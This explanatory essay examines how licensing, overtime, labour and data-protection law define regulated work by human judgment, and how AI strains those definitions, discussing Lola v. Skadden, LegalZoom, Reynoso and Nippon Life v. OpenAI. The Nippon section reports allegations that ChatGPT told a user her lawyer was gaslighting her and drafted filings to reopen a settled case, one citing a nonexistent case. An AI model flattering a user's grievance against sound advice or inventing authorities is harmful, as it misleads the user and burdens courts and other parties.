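# Legal Definitions That Depend on Human Judgment, and What AI Does to Them

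## What does it mean to define regulated work by human judgment?

Licensing laws reserve certain kinds of work, such as giving legal advice, diagnosing disease, auditing company accounts and designing bridges, for people who hold a license. Each of these laws needs a scope-of-practice definition to specify which work is reserved. Drafters have often based that definition on professional judgment, which means applying training and experience to a particular case where no fixed procedure settles the answer. Lawmakers have also used human judgment in related rules that exempt some medical software from regulation, set out how license holders must work, and give people rights against decisions that no human made. AI systems can now do much of the reserved work, and it is unclear how wording about human judgment applies to them.

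### What a license reserves

Utah's Office of Professional Licensure Review (OPLR, 2025) ranks the ways a state can regulate an occupation by how much they restrict people. Under registration, the least restrictive, practitioners give the state their name and some other details, usually with no exam or required schooling. Under voluntary certification, anyone may do the work, but only people the state has approved may use a title like "state certified X". Licensure protects both the title and the work, so doing the work without a license is illegal under any job title. It also adds entry requirements, continuing education and a disciplinary system.

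British law has the same two kinds of protection. According to the Department for Business and Trade's *UK regulated professions and their regulators*, a profession is regulated if people legally need certain qualifications or experience (or must meet some alternative condition) to carry out particular activities or use a protected title. Both kinds appear in *The professions*, a list from the Health and Care Professions Council (HCPC). "Occupational therapist" is a protected title. Hearing aid dispensers have both a protected title and a protected function, so only people on the register may dispense hearing aids.

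Whether a law protects a title or reserves an activity makes a large difference for software. A company doesn't violate a title rule if it never markets its program as an occupational therapist. Somebody has to decide what the work consists of only when a law reserves the activity itself. A law's label doesn't reliably show which kind it is. For example, the National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) notes that some states have "certifications" that people must obtain before they may offer certain services.

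Doing reserved work without a license is unauthorized practice. As Spahn (2018) notes in *Is Your Artificial Intelligence Guilty of the Unauthorized Practice of Law?*, most states make the unauthorized practice of law a crime. A Nebraska statute, quoted by the Nebraska Society of Certified Public Accountants, makes practicing law without admission to the bar a Class III misdemeanor. Courts can also issue injunctions or hold offenders in contempt. In 2009 an Ohio court imposed more than $6 million in penalties on two companies in a case about laypeople selling living-trust packages with licensed lawyers in the background. Lawyers who help such businesses also commit a violation.

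### Why drafters chose judgment

The official reason for reserving legal work is to protect the public. The Nebraska Supreme Court's *Statement of Intent* gives two grounds: people who represent others should have the education, training and experience to do it, and they should answer for their errors. OPLR's test for regulation is a thought experiment about how much harm would follow if a well-meaning but untrained person performed the service. OPLR lists information asymmetry, meaning that the client cannot tell good work from bad, among the things that raise the danger. It also considers how far practitioners exercise clinical judgment and decide independently what a person receives. Judgment is a fair marker of work that raises these concerns together. If a fixed procedure settled the answer, a client or an employer could check the work against it. Without such a procedure, the client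 has to trust the practitioner, and the state regulates the work to make that trust reasonable.

Most definitions list reserved tasks, but a list alone leaves gaps, and courts have found general formulas very hard to write. Spahn collects some of the attempts, including a 1966 Illinois test under which acts are legal practice if they take "more than ordinary business intelligence". In 2001 Washington's supreme court became the first in the country to adopt a formal definition by rule, according to the practice-guide chapter *Unauthorized Practice of Law*. The Washington Courts' *Definition of the Practice of Law* begins with "the application of legal principles and judgment" to another person's circumstances or objectives, where these require the knowledge and skill of someone trained in the law. It then gives examples but states that they don't limit the general definition, so a court can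 apply the rule to a service nobody had thought of in 2001.

The drawback of this formula is that it is vague. The practice guide calls it "somewhat circular", which seems right, since it comes close to defining law practice as whatever needs a lawyer. In September 2002, a task force of the American Bar Association proposed a national definition in nearly the same words. It could not get agreement, so it gave up in March 2003 and advised the states to use their common sense.

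Nebraska adopted the formula, with an addition. The Nebraska Supreme Court's rule mentions judgment twice, as something the practitioner applies and as something the client's circumstances require. It therefore uses judgment to describe both the task and whoever does it. While people did all the work, there was little reason to separate the two, because anyone who completed a task that required judgment had to use judgment to do it.

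### Mechanical, clerical and ministerial work

Lawmakers often explain judgment by naming tasks that don't require it. Florida's bar rules, which Spahn reproduces, let a nonlawyer run a typing service for people who represent themselves. On forms the state's supreme court has not approved, the typist may copy the customer's written answers into the blanks word for word, but may not correct them or talk with the customer about the form. A typist who suggests a remedy or drafts a document for a particular person is practicing law.

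American wage law exempts some administrative employees from overtime pay if, among other conditions, their main duty includes "discretion and independent judgment" on matters of significance. Under *Discretion and independent judgment*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, this generally means comparing possible courses of conduct and then acting or deciding. The section excludes clerical work, tabulating data, and anything "mechanical, repetitive, recurrent or routine". An employee who only tabulates data does not qualify for the exemption, even if their job title is statistician.

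The exclusions also cover skilled work that only applies well-established techniques from a manual. High stakes are not enough either. A messenger who carries large sums of cash exercises no judgment in this sense, however much the employer would lose if the money vanished. But a person can exercise judgment without having final authority. A consultant does so even if superiors may revise the plan before the client sees it, and so does an employee who only makes recommendations. By that reasoning, the judgment in a piece of work can lie with the person who worked out the answer, even if someone more senior signs it.

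"Ministerial" comes from the law on public officials. In *Mississippi v. Johnson* (1867), the US Supreme Court described a ministerial duty as one where "nothing is left to discretion". A registrar who must record every deed that meets the formal requirements has a ministerial duty, but a planning board that weighs whether to allow an exception to its zoning code does not. The word describes how much choice the law leaves the official, whereas "mechanical" and "clerical" describe what the work is like. Working out a pension under a long and badly drafted formula may therefore be ministerial even if most people who try it fail.

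### How sociologists describe professional judgment

In 1970 the sociologists Jamous and Peloille, studying reforms of the French university hospitals, divided work into two dimensions. Technicality covers whatever people can write down as rules and teach to others, and indeterminacy covers tacit judgment. They argued that a high ratio of indeterminacy to technicality distinguishes the professions. Traynor, Boland and Buus (2010), in *Autonomy, evidence and intuition*, describe the dilemma this creates for doctors. Doctors who explain their work as following open rules invite managers and rival occupations to check it, control it or take it over. If they rely on tacit judgment instead, other groups can claim to have as much of it or more, and the profession may lose control of its field.

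Atkinson and colleagues objected in 1977 that the theory leaves unclear whether the ratio measures the work or the way professionals talk about it. This matters for the law, because a legislature that reserves work because it takes judgment is relying on the first reading. Traynor and colleagues' own evidence concerns the second. In 2008 they held three focus groups with 26 registered nurses on specialist courses at a London university. The nurses described their decisions as part guideline and part instinct, but they tended to make the instinct sound more disciplined. One called it a matter of "putting together clinical expertise quickly". Another said that official guidance forbids sponging a feverish child with tepid water, but that in practice nobody can stop a parent who wants to. In the end, the nurses put their own experience above both guidelines and instinct. The researchers treat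 these accounts as nurses presenting a credible professional identity, and the accounts cannot show how much of nursing is indeterminate. They do suggest that professionals have reasons to describe their work as judgment, which matters when a profession helps to draft its own scope of practice.

*Does bibliometric research confer legitimacy to research assessment practice?* summarizes the American sociologist Andrew Abbott's view that professionals apply abstract knowledge to complex individual cases through diagnosis, inference and treatment. Diagnosis sorts the client's problem into a category the profession recognizes, and treatment acts on the problem. Inference is needed when the diagnosis does not make the treatment obvious. *Integrating care for neurodevelopmental disorders by unpacking control*, a study of Swedish child psychiatry, gives the example of an engineer fixing a broken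 bridge, who cannot reuse the blueprint from her last repair and has to make new calculations that a layperson could not follow. To keep its hold on a field, a profession needs inference that is neither so routine that the argument for needing a professional disappears nor so obscure that outsiders see no reason to accept it.

The judgment in legal definitions is closest to what Abbott calls inference, though a hard diagnosis also takes a lot of judgment. Abbott, like Jamous and Peloille, holds that the share of judgment in a task can change, and that it shrinks when someone works out a reliable procedure.

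Whether AI amounts to such a procedure is in dispute. Physicians interviewed for *The Perceived Influence of AI on the Craftsmanship of Physicians* accepted AI for standardized decisions but said that real cases often call for departing from the protocol. In *Professional Judgment in an Era of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, Pasquale argues that people who want to substitute machines for professionals first reduce the job to a set of behaviors aimed at a goal fixed in advance, and that true judgment rests on a different way of knowing the world. If he is right, a machine could match a professional's output without exercising judgment.

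### Four roles for judgment in a rule

Under Washington's definition of law practice, work is regulated only if it involves "legal principles and judgment". A judgment test can also define what nonlawyers may do. The Nebraska Supreme Court lets them represent others before state agencies if, among other conditions, the work does not require a lawyer's knowledge, judgment or skill.

Judgment is an exemption condition when a rule exempts a product from regulation because a human will judge its output. The main American example concerns clinical decision support, software that gives health professionals recommendations about a patient's diagnosis or care. The software is not regulated as a medical device if, among other conditions, the professional can "independently review the basis" for its recommendations. The overtime rule is similar, but it exempts the employer because the employee's own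 work involves judgment.

A rule may instead require someone who already holds a license to exercise judgment. Under the American Bar Association's model rules of conduct, a lawyer "shall exercise independent professional judgment" in representing a client. Engineering has a similar requirement called responsible charge, under which a licensed engineer must directly control and personally supervise engineering work.

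Finally, some rules apply only when no human plays a meaningful part in a decision. For example, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person.

### One contract under all four

Suppose the owner of a small bakery receives a long commercial lease and wants to know which terms could hurt her. Someone has to read the clauses, compare them with the law and with her plans, and tell her what to change.

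In Washington State, this review is law practice if a person does it for a fee, because the rule expressly includes advice on legal rights. An unlicensed consultant who did it would be breaking the law. If software does the whole review, one reading is that nobody applied any judgment, so the work falls below the threshold for law practice and needs no license. Automation then takes the task out of regulation. A federal appeals court reasoned roughly this way about document review in *Lola v. Skadden* (2015). Another reading is that the work stays reserved for lawyers because the bakery owner's circumstances still required a trained lawyer's knowledge.

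When an exemption depends on human judgment, removing that judgment can instead bring an activity under regulation. Suppose a legislature copied the medical-software clause into a law on legal software. A lease-review program would be exempt as long as a lawyer could see why it had flagged each clause and decide for herself. If the company sold the same program directly to bakers, with no lawyer involved, it would be regulated. The overtime rule can already have a similar effect. A nonlawyer at the landlord's firm might be employed mainly to weigh lease terms and recommend changes. If software takes over the weighing and the employee only logs the results, the firm may start to owe overtime.

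If the bakery owner hires a lawyer, and the lawyer uses the program, the work remains regulated throughout, but it is an open question whether the lawyer has done enough. *In re Garas*, one of the cases Spahn quotes, suggests how a court might approach that question. Garas and a nonlawyer had formed a company to handle sales of foreclosed houses for the federal housing department. Nonlawyer employees prepared the deeds, and Garas reviewed them, along with the title searches. The court still found misconduct, in part because he had failed to oversee the company's activities or employees. The case differs from the bakery example because the employees were people, not a program, and because there were other problems, including careless handling of the sale money. But it makes it hard to argue that reviewing the finished document is always enough to meet the lawyer's duty.

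The fourth kind of rule would matter if the bakery were in Paris and its landlord's software checked the signed lease against the owner's payments, found a breach and ended the tenancy without any employee looking at the case. The European restriction on automated decisions would then apply unless the landlord qualified for an exception. Even under the exceptions for contracts and consent, the owner could demand that a human step in. The restriction would not apply if an employee had really weighed the matter. Removing the last person from the review might have freed it from licensing law in Washington, but in Paris it brings the review under the European restriction.

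## If a machine could do a task, is it still legal work?

The best-known answer comes from a dispute about overtime pay. David Lola, a lawyer licensed in California, lived in North Carolina and spent fifteen months there, from April 2012, reviewing documents for the law firm Skadden through a staffing agency, Tower Legal Staffing. He worked 45 to 55 hours a week at a flat $25 an hour. Federal wage law generally requires time and a half after 40 hours, so he sued the firm and the agency. The trial judge dismissed the case, and Lola appealed to the Second Circuit, which decided *Lola v. Skadden, Arps, Slate, Meagher & Flom* in 2015. According to *Lola v. Skadden and the Automation of the Legal Profession* (Simon, Lindsay and colleagues, 2018), no federal appeals court had previously distinguished between the roles of people and machines in legal practice.

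### What Lola did and what the court asked

Lola said he checked documents for search terms, sorted them into categories his employers had fixed in advance, and sometimes blacked out passages according to set protocols. He also alleged in his complaint that review software had marked most of the documents before he saw them.

Most professionals are exempt from overtime pay only if they meet tests of both pay and duties. Lawyers need only hold a license and be "actually engaged" in practicing law. Nobody disputed Lola's license, so the case depended on whether he had practiced law. He argued that his work wasn't legal work, and the law firm replied that its junior lawyers did the same work all the time.

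Lola wanted a national definition of law practice. The judges declined to write one because the states license and discipline lawyers. They applied North Carolina's law because Lola had lived and worked there and the state had a strong interest in seeing a resident fairly paid, although he held his license in California, Skadden had its office in New York, and the underlying lawsuit was in Ohio.

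North Carolina's statute covers "performing any legal service" for someone else and leaves open whether document review counts. The trial judge concluded that all document review is law practice, because a state bar ethics opinion on sending work to assistants abroad listed it among legal support services. The Second Circuit pointed out that the same opinion let foreign assistants review documents but barred them from exercising independent legal judgment for a client. The judges inferred that law practice in North Carolina involves "at least a modicum of independent legal judgment". They found support in two decisions by the state's trial courts, one of which mentioned the "scrivener's exception". That exception lets an unlicensed person write down what a customer provides but not add advice, much like Florida's rule for typing services. The judges found no North Carolina case that directly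 answered the question, and said they might have referred it to the state's own courts if North Carolina had a procedure for that.

By his own account Lola had exercised no legal judgment at all, so the judges revived his case.

### How little the ruling settled

On a motion to dismiss, judges must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the court held only that Lola had described work that might not be law practice. The Courthouse News headline *Doc Review Not a Legal Service, 2nd Cir. Rules* (2015) overstates that holding. If the case had gone on, his employers would have had to prove that he had practiced law, since courts treat the overtime exemptions as defenses, as Simon and colleagues note. The employers disputed his description. Their lawyer told the judges that Lola sometimes redacted documents and "had to know what he was redacting". Tower's lawyers also argued that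 his résumé showed document review to be legal work, according to the ABA Journal's *Lawyer suing for document-review OT applies for job with defendant*.

The parties settled in December 2015, so no court ever decided whether Lola had practiced law. Lola and two other lawyers shared $75,000, and the staffing agency paid all of it, according to the ABA Journal's *Skadden, staffing agency OK payment of $75K to doc-review lawyer trio*. A judge approved the deal on December 22, according to Farrell Fritz's *In Parallel Case to Lola v. Skadden Arps* (2016).

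It is also unclear whether the ruling binds later panels of the same court. Second Circuit summary orders set no precedent and carry a notice that identifies them. This ruling has no such notice and is a full opinion signed by Judge Rosemary Pooler. But lawyers cite it to the Federal Appendix, which collects decisions that courts did not select for official publication. Either way, North Carolina's courts ultimately decide what counts as practicing law in that state, and they are free to disagree with the ruling.

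The remark about machines has a weaker basis than the rest. Neither side had raised automation in its appeal briefs or before the trial judge. At oral argument, Judge Raymond Lohier asked the employers' lawyer how checking for search terms could be law practice when a computer can do it. In Simon and colleagues' transcript, the lawyer replied that it would not be law practice "if a computer is doing it", but that those were not the facts of the case. In the written opinion, the judges said both sides had agreed that someone who reviews documents by doing "tasks that could otherwise be performed entirely by a machine" cannot be said to practice law. The lawyer had conceded only that work done by a computer is not law practice, but the judges treated him as conceding the same about any work a person does that a computer could do.

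### Does automating a task take it out of legal practice?

The ruling can support the narrow claim that Lola's sorting was not law practice because he used no judgment. On this reading, the comparison with a machine shows how little freedom he had. The ruling can also support the much broader claim that any task stops being law practice once a machine can do all of it, even if the person doing it uses judgment.

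Building on the sweeping claim, Simon and colleagues reason that if people who do tasks a machine could do are not practicing law, then those tasks are no longer law practice. Software makers can then take work out of the profession by automating it. As the software improves, more tasks leave, and the profession's rules may stop applying to them. A ban on unauthorized practice would have little force against a program, since anything the program could do alone would fall outside the ban. Simon and colleagues credit this last point to Noah Waisberg, head of the contract-software company Kira Systems, who said in 2015 that a machine could never commit unauthorized practice. They also concede that the ruling set no binding precedent on document review, and that the trial judge could still have found that Lola practiced law.

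The opinion offers some support for this. The judges wrote "we therefore vacate" directly after the sentence about machines, as if one followed from the other. The article is also right that the ruling matters beyond wages, because the court took its test from the state's licensing statute and cases on unauthorized practice.

But the rest of the opinion fits the narrow claim better. The judges reached the judgment test before they mentioned machines, and the North Carolina sources they relied on concern judgment. They presented the machine point as agreed on by the parties, so they did not need to decide whether it was correct. The sweeping claim also conflicts with cases they cited with approval. An Oregon court, for example, had defined law practice as exercising professional judgment to apply legal principles to another person's individual needs. A lawyer who does that for a client is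 practicing law under that definition, even if a program could have given the same advice.

In 2015, Judge Lohier had in mind a computer matching search terms, a task that leaves a person little to decide. The judges were not considering software that could do work people do by exercising judgment, so it made sense to treat a machine's ability to do a task as a sign that the worker used no judgment. That sign is much less reliable once such software exists.

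### One email, three ways to review it

Suppose a customer sues a company over its rebates, and the company has to hand over relevant emails. In one, the company's in-house lawyer writes to a sales manager about changing the rebate terms and copies an outside consultant.

Suppose a contract lawyer finds the word "rebate" in an email, puts the email in the category listed for that word on her code sheet, and blacks out the phone numbers according to the sheet's instructions. Lola described this kind of work. If her employer cannot show that she did anything more, she has a good argument that she was not practicing law and that her employer owes her overtime.

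A contract lawyer may also have to decide whether an email is privileged, meaning that the company may withhold it as a confidential communication with its lawyer. The answer can depend on whether an in-house lawyer was giving legal or business advice, or whether copying in a consultant broke the confidentiality. These questions take legal judgment, but courts require little of it to treat the work as legal. In *Henig v. Quinn Emanuel Urquhart & Sullivan, LLP* (S.D.N.Y. 2015), a contract lawyer, William Henig, had tagged 12,938 documents in two months. Henig said that his supervisors' spoken instructions had reduced the job to matching names and terms against lists. Judge Ronnie Abrams accepted this for the sake of argument and still ruled against him under New York law.

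Judge Abrams relied partly on one document that Henig had tagged as "key" because it "didn't seem like something that should be buried". She reasoned that he must also have used judgment on the documents he decided not to tag that way. He had also guessed that a privilege for government deliberations covered another document, based on which body had written it. His decision was final for most of the 2,835 documents he marked as outside the other side's requests, because nobody else checked them. His lawyer argued that the work took "a modicum of human judgment, but no legal judgment", and admitted that Henig had never claimed a machine could do it. After this ruling, a reviewer in New York who departs from the code sheet even occasionally will find it hard to win overtime.

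If software does the whole review, sorting by search term still requires no legal judgment, so it is not law practice under the test in *Lola*. The software's privilege decision is as hard to classify as the software review of the bakery lease, because the answer depends on whether legal judgment is a feature of the task or of whoever does it. The judges in *Lola* didn't have to decide which, because the reviewer was a person.

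Under the sweeping claim, a human privilege reviewer would stop practicing law once some program could decide without help whether documents are privileged, although she reads and reasons exactly as she did before. She would gain a right to overtime because another company sells that program, even if her own firm doesn't own it. This strange result is a good reason to think that the judges meant something narrower.

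### Losing judgment and gaining overtime

Many office workers outside law can also gain the right to overtime pay when software takes over the judgment in their jobs, because the administrative exemption depends on workers exercising judgment themselves. The exemption for learned professionals has its own version of this test, "the consistent exercise of discretion and judgment" (Kelley and Malone 2024).

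Suppose a bank analyst decides which small businesses get loans. The Code of Federal Regulations lists factors that point toward independent judgment, including authority to commit the employer on matters with significant financial impact and to depart from established policies without prior approval. The analyst has both, so she probably gets no overtime. Then the bank buys a program that scores each application and issues the decision, and she now checks that the file is complete and sends the letter. Whiteford's *Employment Law Update* (2025), a law firm's warning to employers, describes this kind of change as a shift from "decision-maker" to "button-pusher". Her title and salary are the same, but she now has a good claim to overtime.

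Using AI does not automatically have this effect. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Use of manuals* (2011), employees can stay exempt while relying on manuals about complex legal, financial or technical matters that only people with specialized knowledge can interpret. By analogy, the analyst would have a fair case for staying exempt if she received only a score and had to work out whether it made sense for a seasonal business. Holland & Hart's *AI and the FLSA* adds that software can take over routine tasks and leave staff more time to advise and analyze, which would strengthen their case for exemption.

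Whether an employee is exempt from overtime can also depend on state law. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Boosts Chances White-Collar Jobs Are Eligible for Overtime* (2025), the employer-side lawyer Brett Bartlett explains that the federal test is based on an employee's key value to the employer, not on a count of hours. In California, exempt work must fill more than half the employee's time. If the analyst still spent one day a week on difficult loans, she might be exempt under federal law but owed overtime in California.

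Lawyers disagree about how strong these claims will be. Zack Domb, who represents workers, told Bloomberg Law that AI is "quietly replacing the judgment that once justified exempt status" and said he expects more lawsuits. Bartlett expects "superficial" claims that AI tools have replaced responsibilities they only assist with. Each lawyer's view suits their clients, and the courts have given little guidance. In August 2025 Bloomberg Law found few wage cases involving AI, and its examples were the suits by Lola and Henig.

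Some 2026 rulings offer a useful comparison, although the reports of them don't mention AI. In February a federal court in Pennsylvania held that recruiters at the staffing firm TEKsystems did not qualify for the administrative exemption, according to Bloomberg Law's *Recruiters Score Wins in Overtime Lawsuit Against Staffing Firm* (2026). Fisher Phillips' *Federal Court Rules IT Recruiters Are Not Exempt From OT Pay* (2026) explains that the court compared them to "personnel clerks" who screen applicants against minimum qualifications set by managers. The recruiters had some freedom in how they found candidates, but account managers approved their recommendations and clients made the hiring decisions. The recruiters would probably have fared no worse if a program had set the qualifications. In January, by contrast, a Michigan court found a safety engineer exempt, in a job that included supervising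 other people's conduct on building sites, according to Bloomberg Law's *Construction Company Nabs Early Win in Engineer's Overtime Case* (2026).

Judgment alone doesn't make someone exempt. The Eleventh Circuit (2026) reaffirmed in February that the administrative exemption excludes "production" employees, who produce what the business sells rather than help run it. The exemption also requires a minimum salary, which the Labor Department formally returned to $684 a week ($35,568 a year) in May 2026 after a court had struck down a higher figure, according to Gibson Dunn's *FLSA Litigation and Regulatory Update* (2026). Many office workers earn more than that, so their right to overtime depends on what they do.

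### Supervisors who stop supervising

Union law has a similar test. The National Labor Relations Act gives most private-sector employees the right to organize but excludes supervisors. A supervisor is someone with at least one of a dozen listed powers over other employees, such as hiring, disciplining or assigning them, if using that power requires "independent judgment."

In *NLRB v. Kentucky River Community Care* (2001), the National Labor Relations Board, which administers the act, argued that nurses do not use independent judgment when they rely on ordinary professional skill to direct less-skilled staff. The US Supreme Court rejected this because the act makes no exception for professional judgment. But it accepted that an employer's orders can be so detailed that a task requires too little judgment to make someone a supervisor. In *Oakwood Healthcare* (2006), a case about hospital charge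 nurses, who assign other nurses to patients, the Board held that judgment is not independent if detailed instructions dictate the choice, whether from company rules, a superior or a union contract. Charge nurses who weighed patients' conditions against the skills of the available nurses used independent judgment, so they counted as supervisors.

Suppose the hospital installs a program that scores each patient's needs and assigns the nurses. If the charge nurse has to post the program's list unchanged, the list is much like detailed instructions from her employer. She would probably stop being a supervisor and gain the right to join a union, unless she held another of the listed powers. But if she can change the list, and she moves an experienced nurse to a patient whose score she thinks is too low, she is still using independent judgment and would probably remain a supervisor.

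## Can software practice law without a license?

Overtime and union cases depend on how much judgment a human worker used. When a company sells legal software directly to the public, there may be no such worker, and courts have to decide whether the company practiced law through its product. Before chatbots existed, American courts faced this question several times and mostly ruled against the software companies. Their reasons differed, and some apply much better than others to language models.

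### Quicken Family Lawyer

In the 1990s Parsons Technology sold Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that contained legal forms and instructions for filling them in. The Harvard law professor Arthur Miller appeared in it as a guide. A committee of six lawyers and three laypeople, which enforced the ban on unauthorized practice in Texas, sued to stop the sales, according to Casebriefsco's *Unauthorized Practice Of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology, Inc*. The committee said that the program acted as a high-tech lawyer because it questioned its "client", suggested documents and prepared them. *Missouri Federal Court Says LegalZoom Could be Engaged in the Unauthorized Practice* (Balasubramani, 2011) quotes the court's account of these allegations, which includes the word "cyber-lawyer".

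In January 1999 a federal court in Texas ruled for the committee. According to a summary on the study site Casebriefs, the court held that even advising someone whether to file a form is law practice, because it takes legal skill and knowledge. This test depends only on the advice, so by that reasoning a company can practice law through a program that no employee touches after the sale.

Within a few months, Texas amended its statute and an appeals court vacated the ruling, as Schindler notes in a law review comment on the document service LegalZoom. The ruling has no force as precedent, but the amendment does not show that the court misread the old statute.

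### Bankruptcy software that "knows the law"

In January 2002 a debtor named Jayson Reynoso paid $219 for 60 days' access to a website called the Ziinet Bankruptcy Engine. Its owner, Henry Ihejirika, was not a lawyer. The site advertised the software as "an expert system" that "knows the law", including the law of the customer's own state. It also offered a "Bankruptcy Vault" of supposed loopholes, such as ways to hide a bankruptcy from credit bureaus.

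Judge Fletcher (2007), in *In Re Jayson Reynoso*, described how the program prepared Reynoso's bankruptcy papers. Reynoso typed his debts, income and property into boxes. The program reworded his answers, decided where they belonged on the official forms, and chose the exemptions, which are the legal grounds for keeping property from creditors. One form cited a section of California's civil procedure code that Reynoso had never typed in. The program also wrote a statement for him to sign under penalty of perjury, which said he had prepared everything himself "without any human intervention other than mine" and omitted the fee he had paid. The official handling the bankruptcy noticed errors in the papers, questioned Reynoso and learned about the website.

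The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, first considered whether Ihejirika's company fell under the federal law that regulates nonlawyers who prepare bankruptcy papers for pay. The company argued that it only licensed software and that its customers prepared their own papers. The judges disagreed, because customers just supplied data and printed the finished forms. The law applies to any "person" who prepares the papers, and the Bankruptcy Code counts corporations as persons.

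The judges then asked whether the company had practiced law under California's rules. Typing up someone's answers is clerical work in California, and a detailed manual for the general public may also be allowed. The company had gone further. It had claimed legal expertise, comparing its services to those of a "top-notch bankruptcy lawyer", and its software had chosen exemptions and supplied legal citations for a particular debtor. An earlier court had held that choosing an exemption for a debtor requires legal judgment, even if the person choosing gives no explanation. Fletcher called the result "personalized — albeit automated — counsel" and held that it was unauthorized practice because no lawyer had provided it.

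The judges asked whether the program's choices were of a kind that requires judgment, and they treated those choices as the company's conduct. They therefore did not need to decide whether the program itself had any judgment. They relied on several features of the business "taken together", so the ruling does not establish which ones were necessary. In a footnote, they expressed no view on whether "software alone, or other types of programs" would be practicing law.

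### LegalZoom's employees

LegalZoom brought a similar idea to a mass market. *Can software practice law?* (Parloff, 2011) describes it as a do-it-yourself service that launched in 2001 and compares such services to tax software. Todd Janson paid $121.95 for a will, and two other customers paid $249 for the papers to set up a company. The three sued in Missouri on behalf of all customers in their position.

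LegalZoom's service was simpler than Ihejirika's. According to Judge Laughrey (2011), in *Janson v. Legalzoom.com, Inc*, customers answered an online questionnaire that worked as a decision tree. If a customer said she had no children, the program skipped the questions about children and removed the matching clauses from her will. Lawyers licensed outside Missouri had written the standard text. Two Missouri customers who asked for the same document and gave the same answers would receive identical copies. Employees checked the answers for spelling and consistency, fixed the page breaks and mailed the document. They gave no advice, and the customers who sued had never thought they were getting any.

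LegalZoom argued in its brief that when decision-tree software puts answers into a form, "the customer is creating the document". It said its product was no different from blank forms sold with instructions, which the customers accepted as legal. Missouri's supreme court had already allowed the sale of do-it-yourself divorce kits, provided the seller gave no personal advice.

Laughrey was not persuaded. The buyer of a divorce kit has to choose the right clauses, but LegalZoom's advertisements promised that after a few questions "LegalZoom takes over". She wrote that the service went beyond self-help "because of the role played by its human employees", and she counted programming as part of that role. An employee had used Missouri law to write the decision tree, and in her view "it is that human input that creates the legal document". She saw little difference between this and a lawyer who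 questions a client and then drafts a will. She refused to throw out the claims, except those about patent and trademark applications. The two sides agreed to settle within weeks, so the case never reached a jury.

In Adams Drafting's *LegalZoom and the Slippery Slope of Unauthorized-Practice-of-Law Analysis*, contract-drafting specialist Ken Adams objects that the employees who handled the orders did only ministerial work, which nobody would call practicing law. He adds that people also write printed kits, so a human author cannot be what separates LegalZoom from a kit. The second objection seems right. A commenter on the post suggested a better distinction, which is that someone using a printed kit has to do part of the legal analysis, while LegalZoom's customers only answer questions and the program makes the decisions. That argument works whether or not a human wrote the program's rules.

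### From decision trees to language models

A decision tree contains legal choices that people made in advance. LegalZoom's lawyers had written the standard clauses of Janson's will before he visited the site. A language model generates each document by predicting text from the whole conversation rather than choosing from finished clauses, so two people with the same problem may receive different advice.

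This weakens the arguments on both sides of the LegalZoom case. A company that sells a language model cannot easily claim to be a publisher of forms, because nobody at the company has read the document a customer receives. It is also harder to call the customer the author if she only described her problem and asked what to do. Laughrey's reasoning is weaker too, because the engineers who train a model don't select principles of Missouri law for it to apply, and they may not know any. A court could count the training itself as the human input, but that would mean only that people had built the product, which is also true of Adams's printed kits.

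The reasoning in *Reynoso* is easier to apply to a language model. The judges relied on what the program chose for the customer and did not ask which employee had written the rule behind each choice.

### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

On March 4, 2026, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in federal court in Chicago. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* calls it one of the first suits to accuse a major AI platform of unauthorized practice of law. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) reports that two recent studies found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of filings by people who represent themselves.

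The facts so far come mostly from Nippon's complaint. Graciela Dela Torre had disability insurance from Nippon through her employer. Nippon stopped paying her benefits in 2021, and she sued. In January 2024 she accepted a settlement, gave up all claims about the policy, and had the case dismissed with prejudice, which meant she could not bring it again. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening it, and he explained that she couldn't. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT, asked whether he was gaslighting her, and got the answer that he was.

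Dela Torre fired her lawyers, described the settlement to ChatGPT and asked how to get out of it. ChatGPT produced arguments under the federal rule for reopening judgments, including a claim that her lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page. It then drafted the motion. The judge denied it in February 2025, writing that second thoughts were "not a valid reason" to reopen the lawsuit. By then she had sued two other companies, and in March she added Nippon to that case. Nippon counts 44 motions and similar papers in it, plus 14 requests that the judge accept facts without proof. It alleges that she used ChatGPT to draft all of them, and that one cited a case that does not exist.

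Nippon puts its costs at about $300,000. It wants that amount plus $10 million in punitive damages, and an order that would stop OpenAI from practicing law in Illinois. It claims that OpenAI interfered with the settlement contract, helped Dela Torre abuse the court process, and practiced law without a license. Only the last claim requires a ruling on what counts as practicing law.

Nippon bases that claim on the Illinois Attorney Act, under which "no person" may practice law without a license from the state's supreme court. Kalish traces the act to the 19th century. In 1841 the Illinois Supreme Court relied on it to reject a brief signed by a litigant's unlicensed agent, and said the restriction protected litigants from the "unskillfulness of pretenders". Nippon takes its definition of law practice from a 1933 decision by the same court. That definition covers preparing court papers and "all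 advice to clients" on legal matters. Unlike Washington's definition, the passage Nippon quotes does not mention judgment.

Illinois also has the Corporation Practice of Law Prohibition Act of 1917, which bans corporations from providing legal services. Kalish calls it "the obvious fit" for a company that allegedly gives legal advice through a chatbot, but Nippon did not plead it. Under that act, OpenAI would have little room to argue that it is the wrong kind of entity, though Nippon would still have to show that ChatGPT's answers were legal services. The complaint is also inconsistent about who practiced law. In some places it alleges that OpenAI did so through ChatGPT, and in others that ChatGPT itself did so and does not belong to the Illinois bar, as if the program were the defendant.

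### Does it matter that ChatGPT is not a person?

In May 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. According to RTÉ, the company argued that ChatGPT is not a person and neither has nor uses legal knowledge or skill. OpenAI called ChatGPT a tool that predicts likely outputs, according to Mealey's *OpenAI* (2026). The company added that Dela Torre had a right to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool, and that it was up to the judge in her own cases to decide whether her arguments were appropriate.

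The point about personhood is true, but it settles little because Nippon sued OpenAI, not ChatGPT. Thomson Reuters reports an exchange in which Cunningham said AI cannot commit unauthorized practice because it is not a person, and Player answered that the corporation that made the AI is legally a person. *Reynoso* supports Player, since the judges treated the program's output as the company's conduct. But a judge in Illinois does not have to follow the Ninth Circuit and could read the Attorney Act more narrowly.

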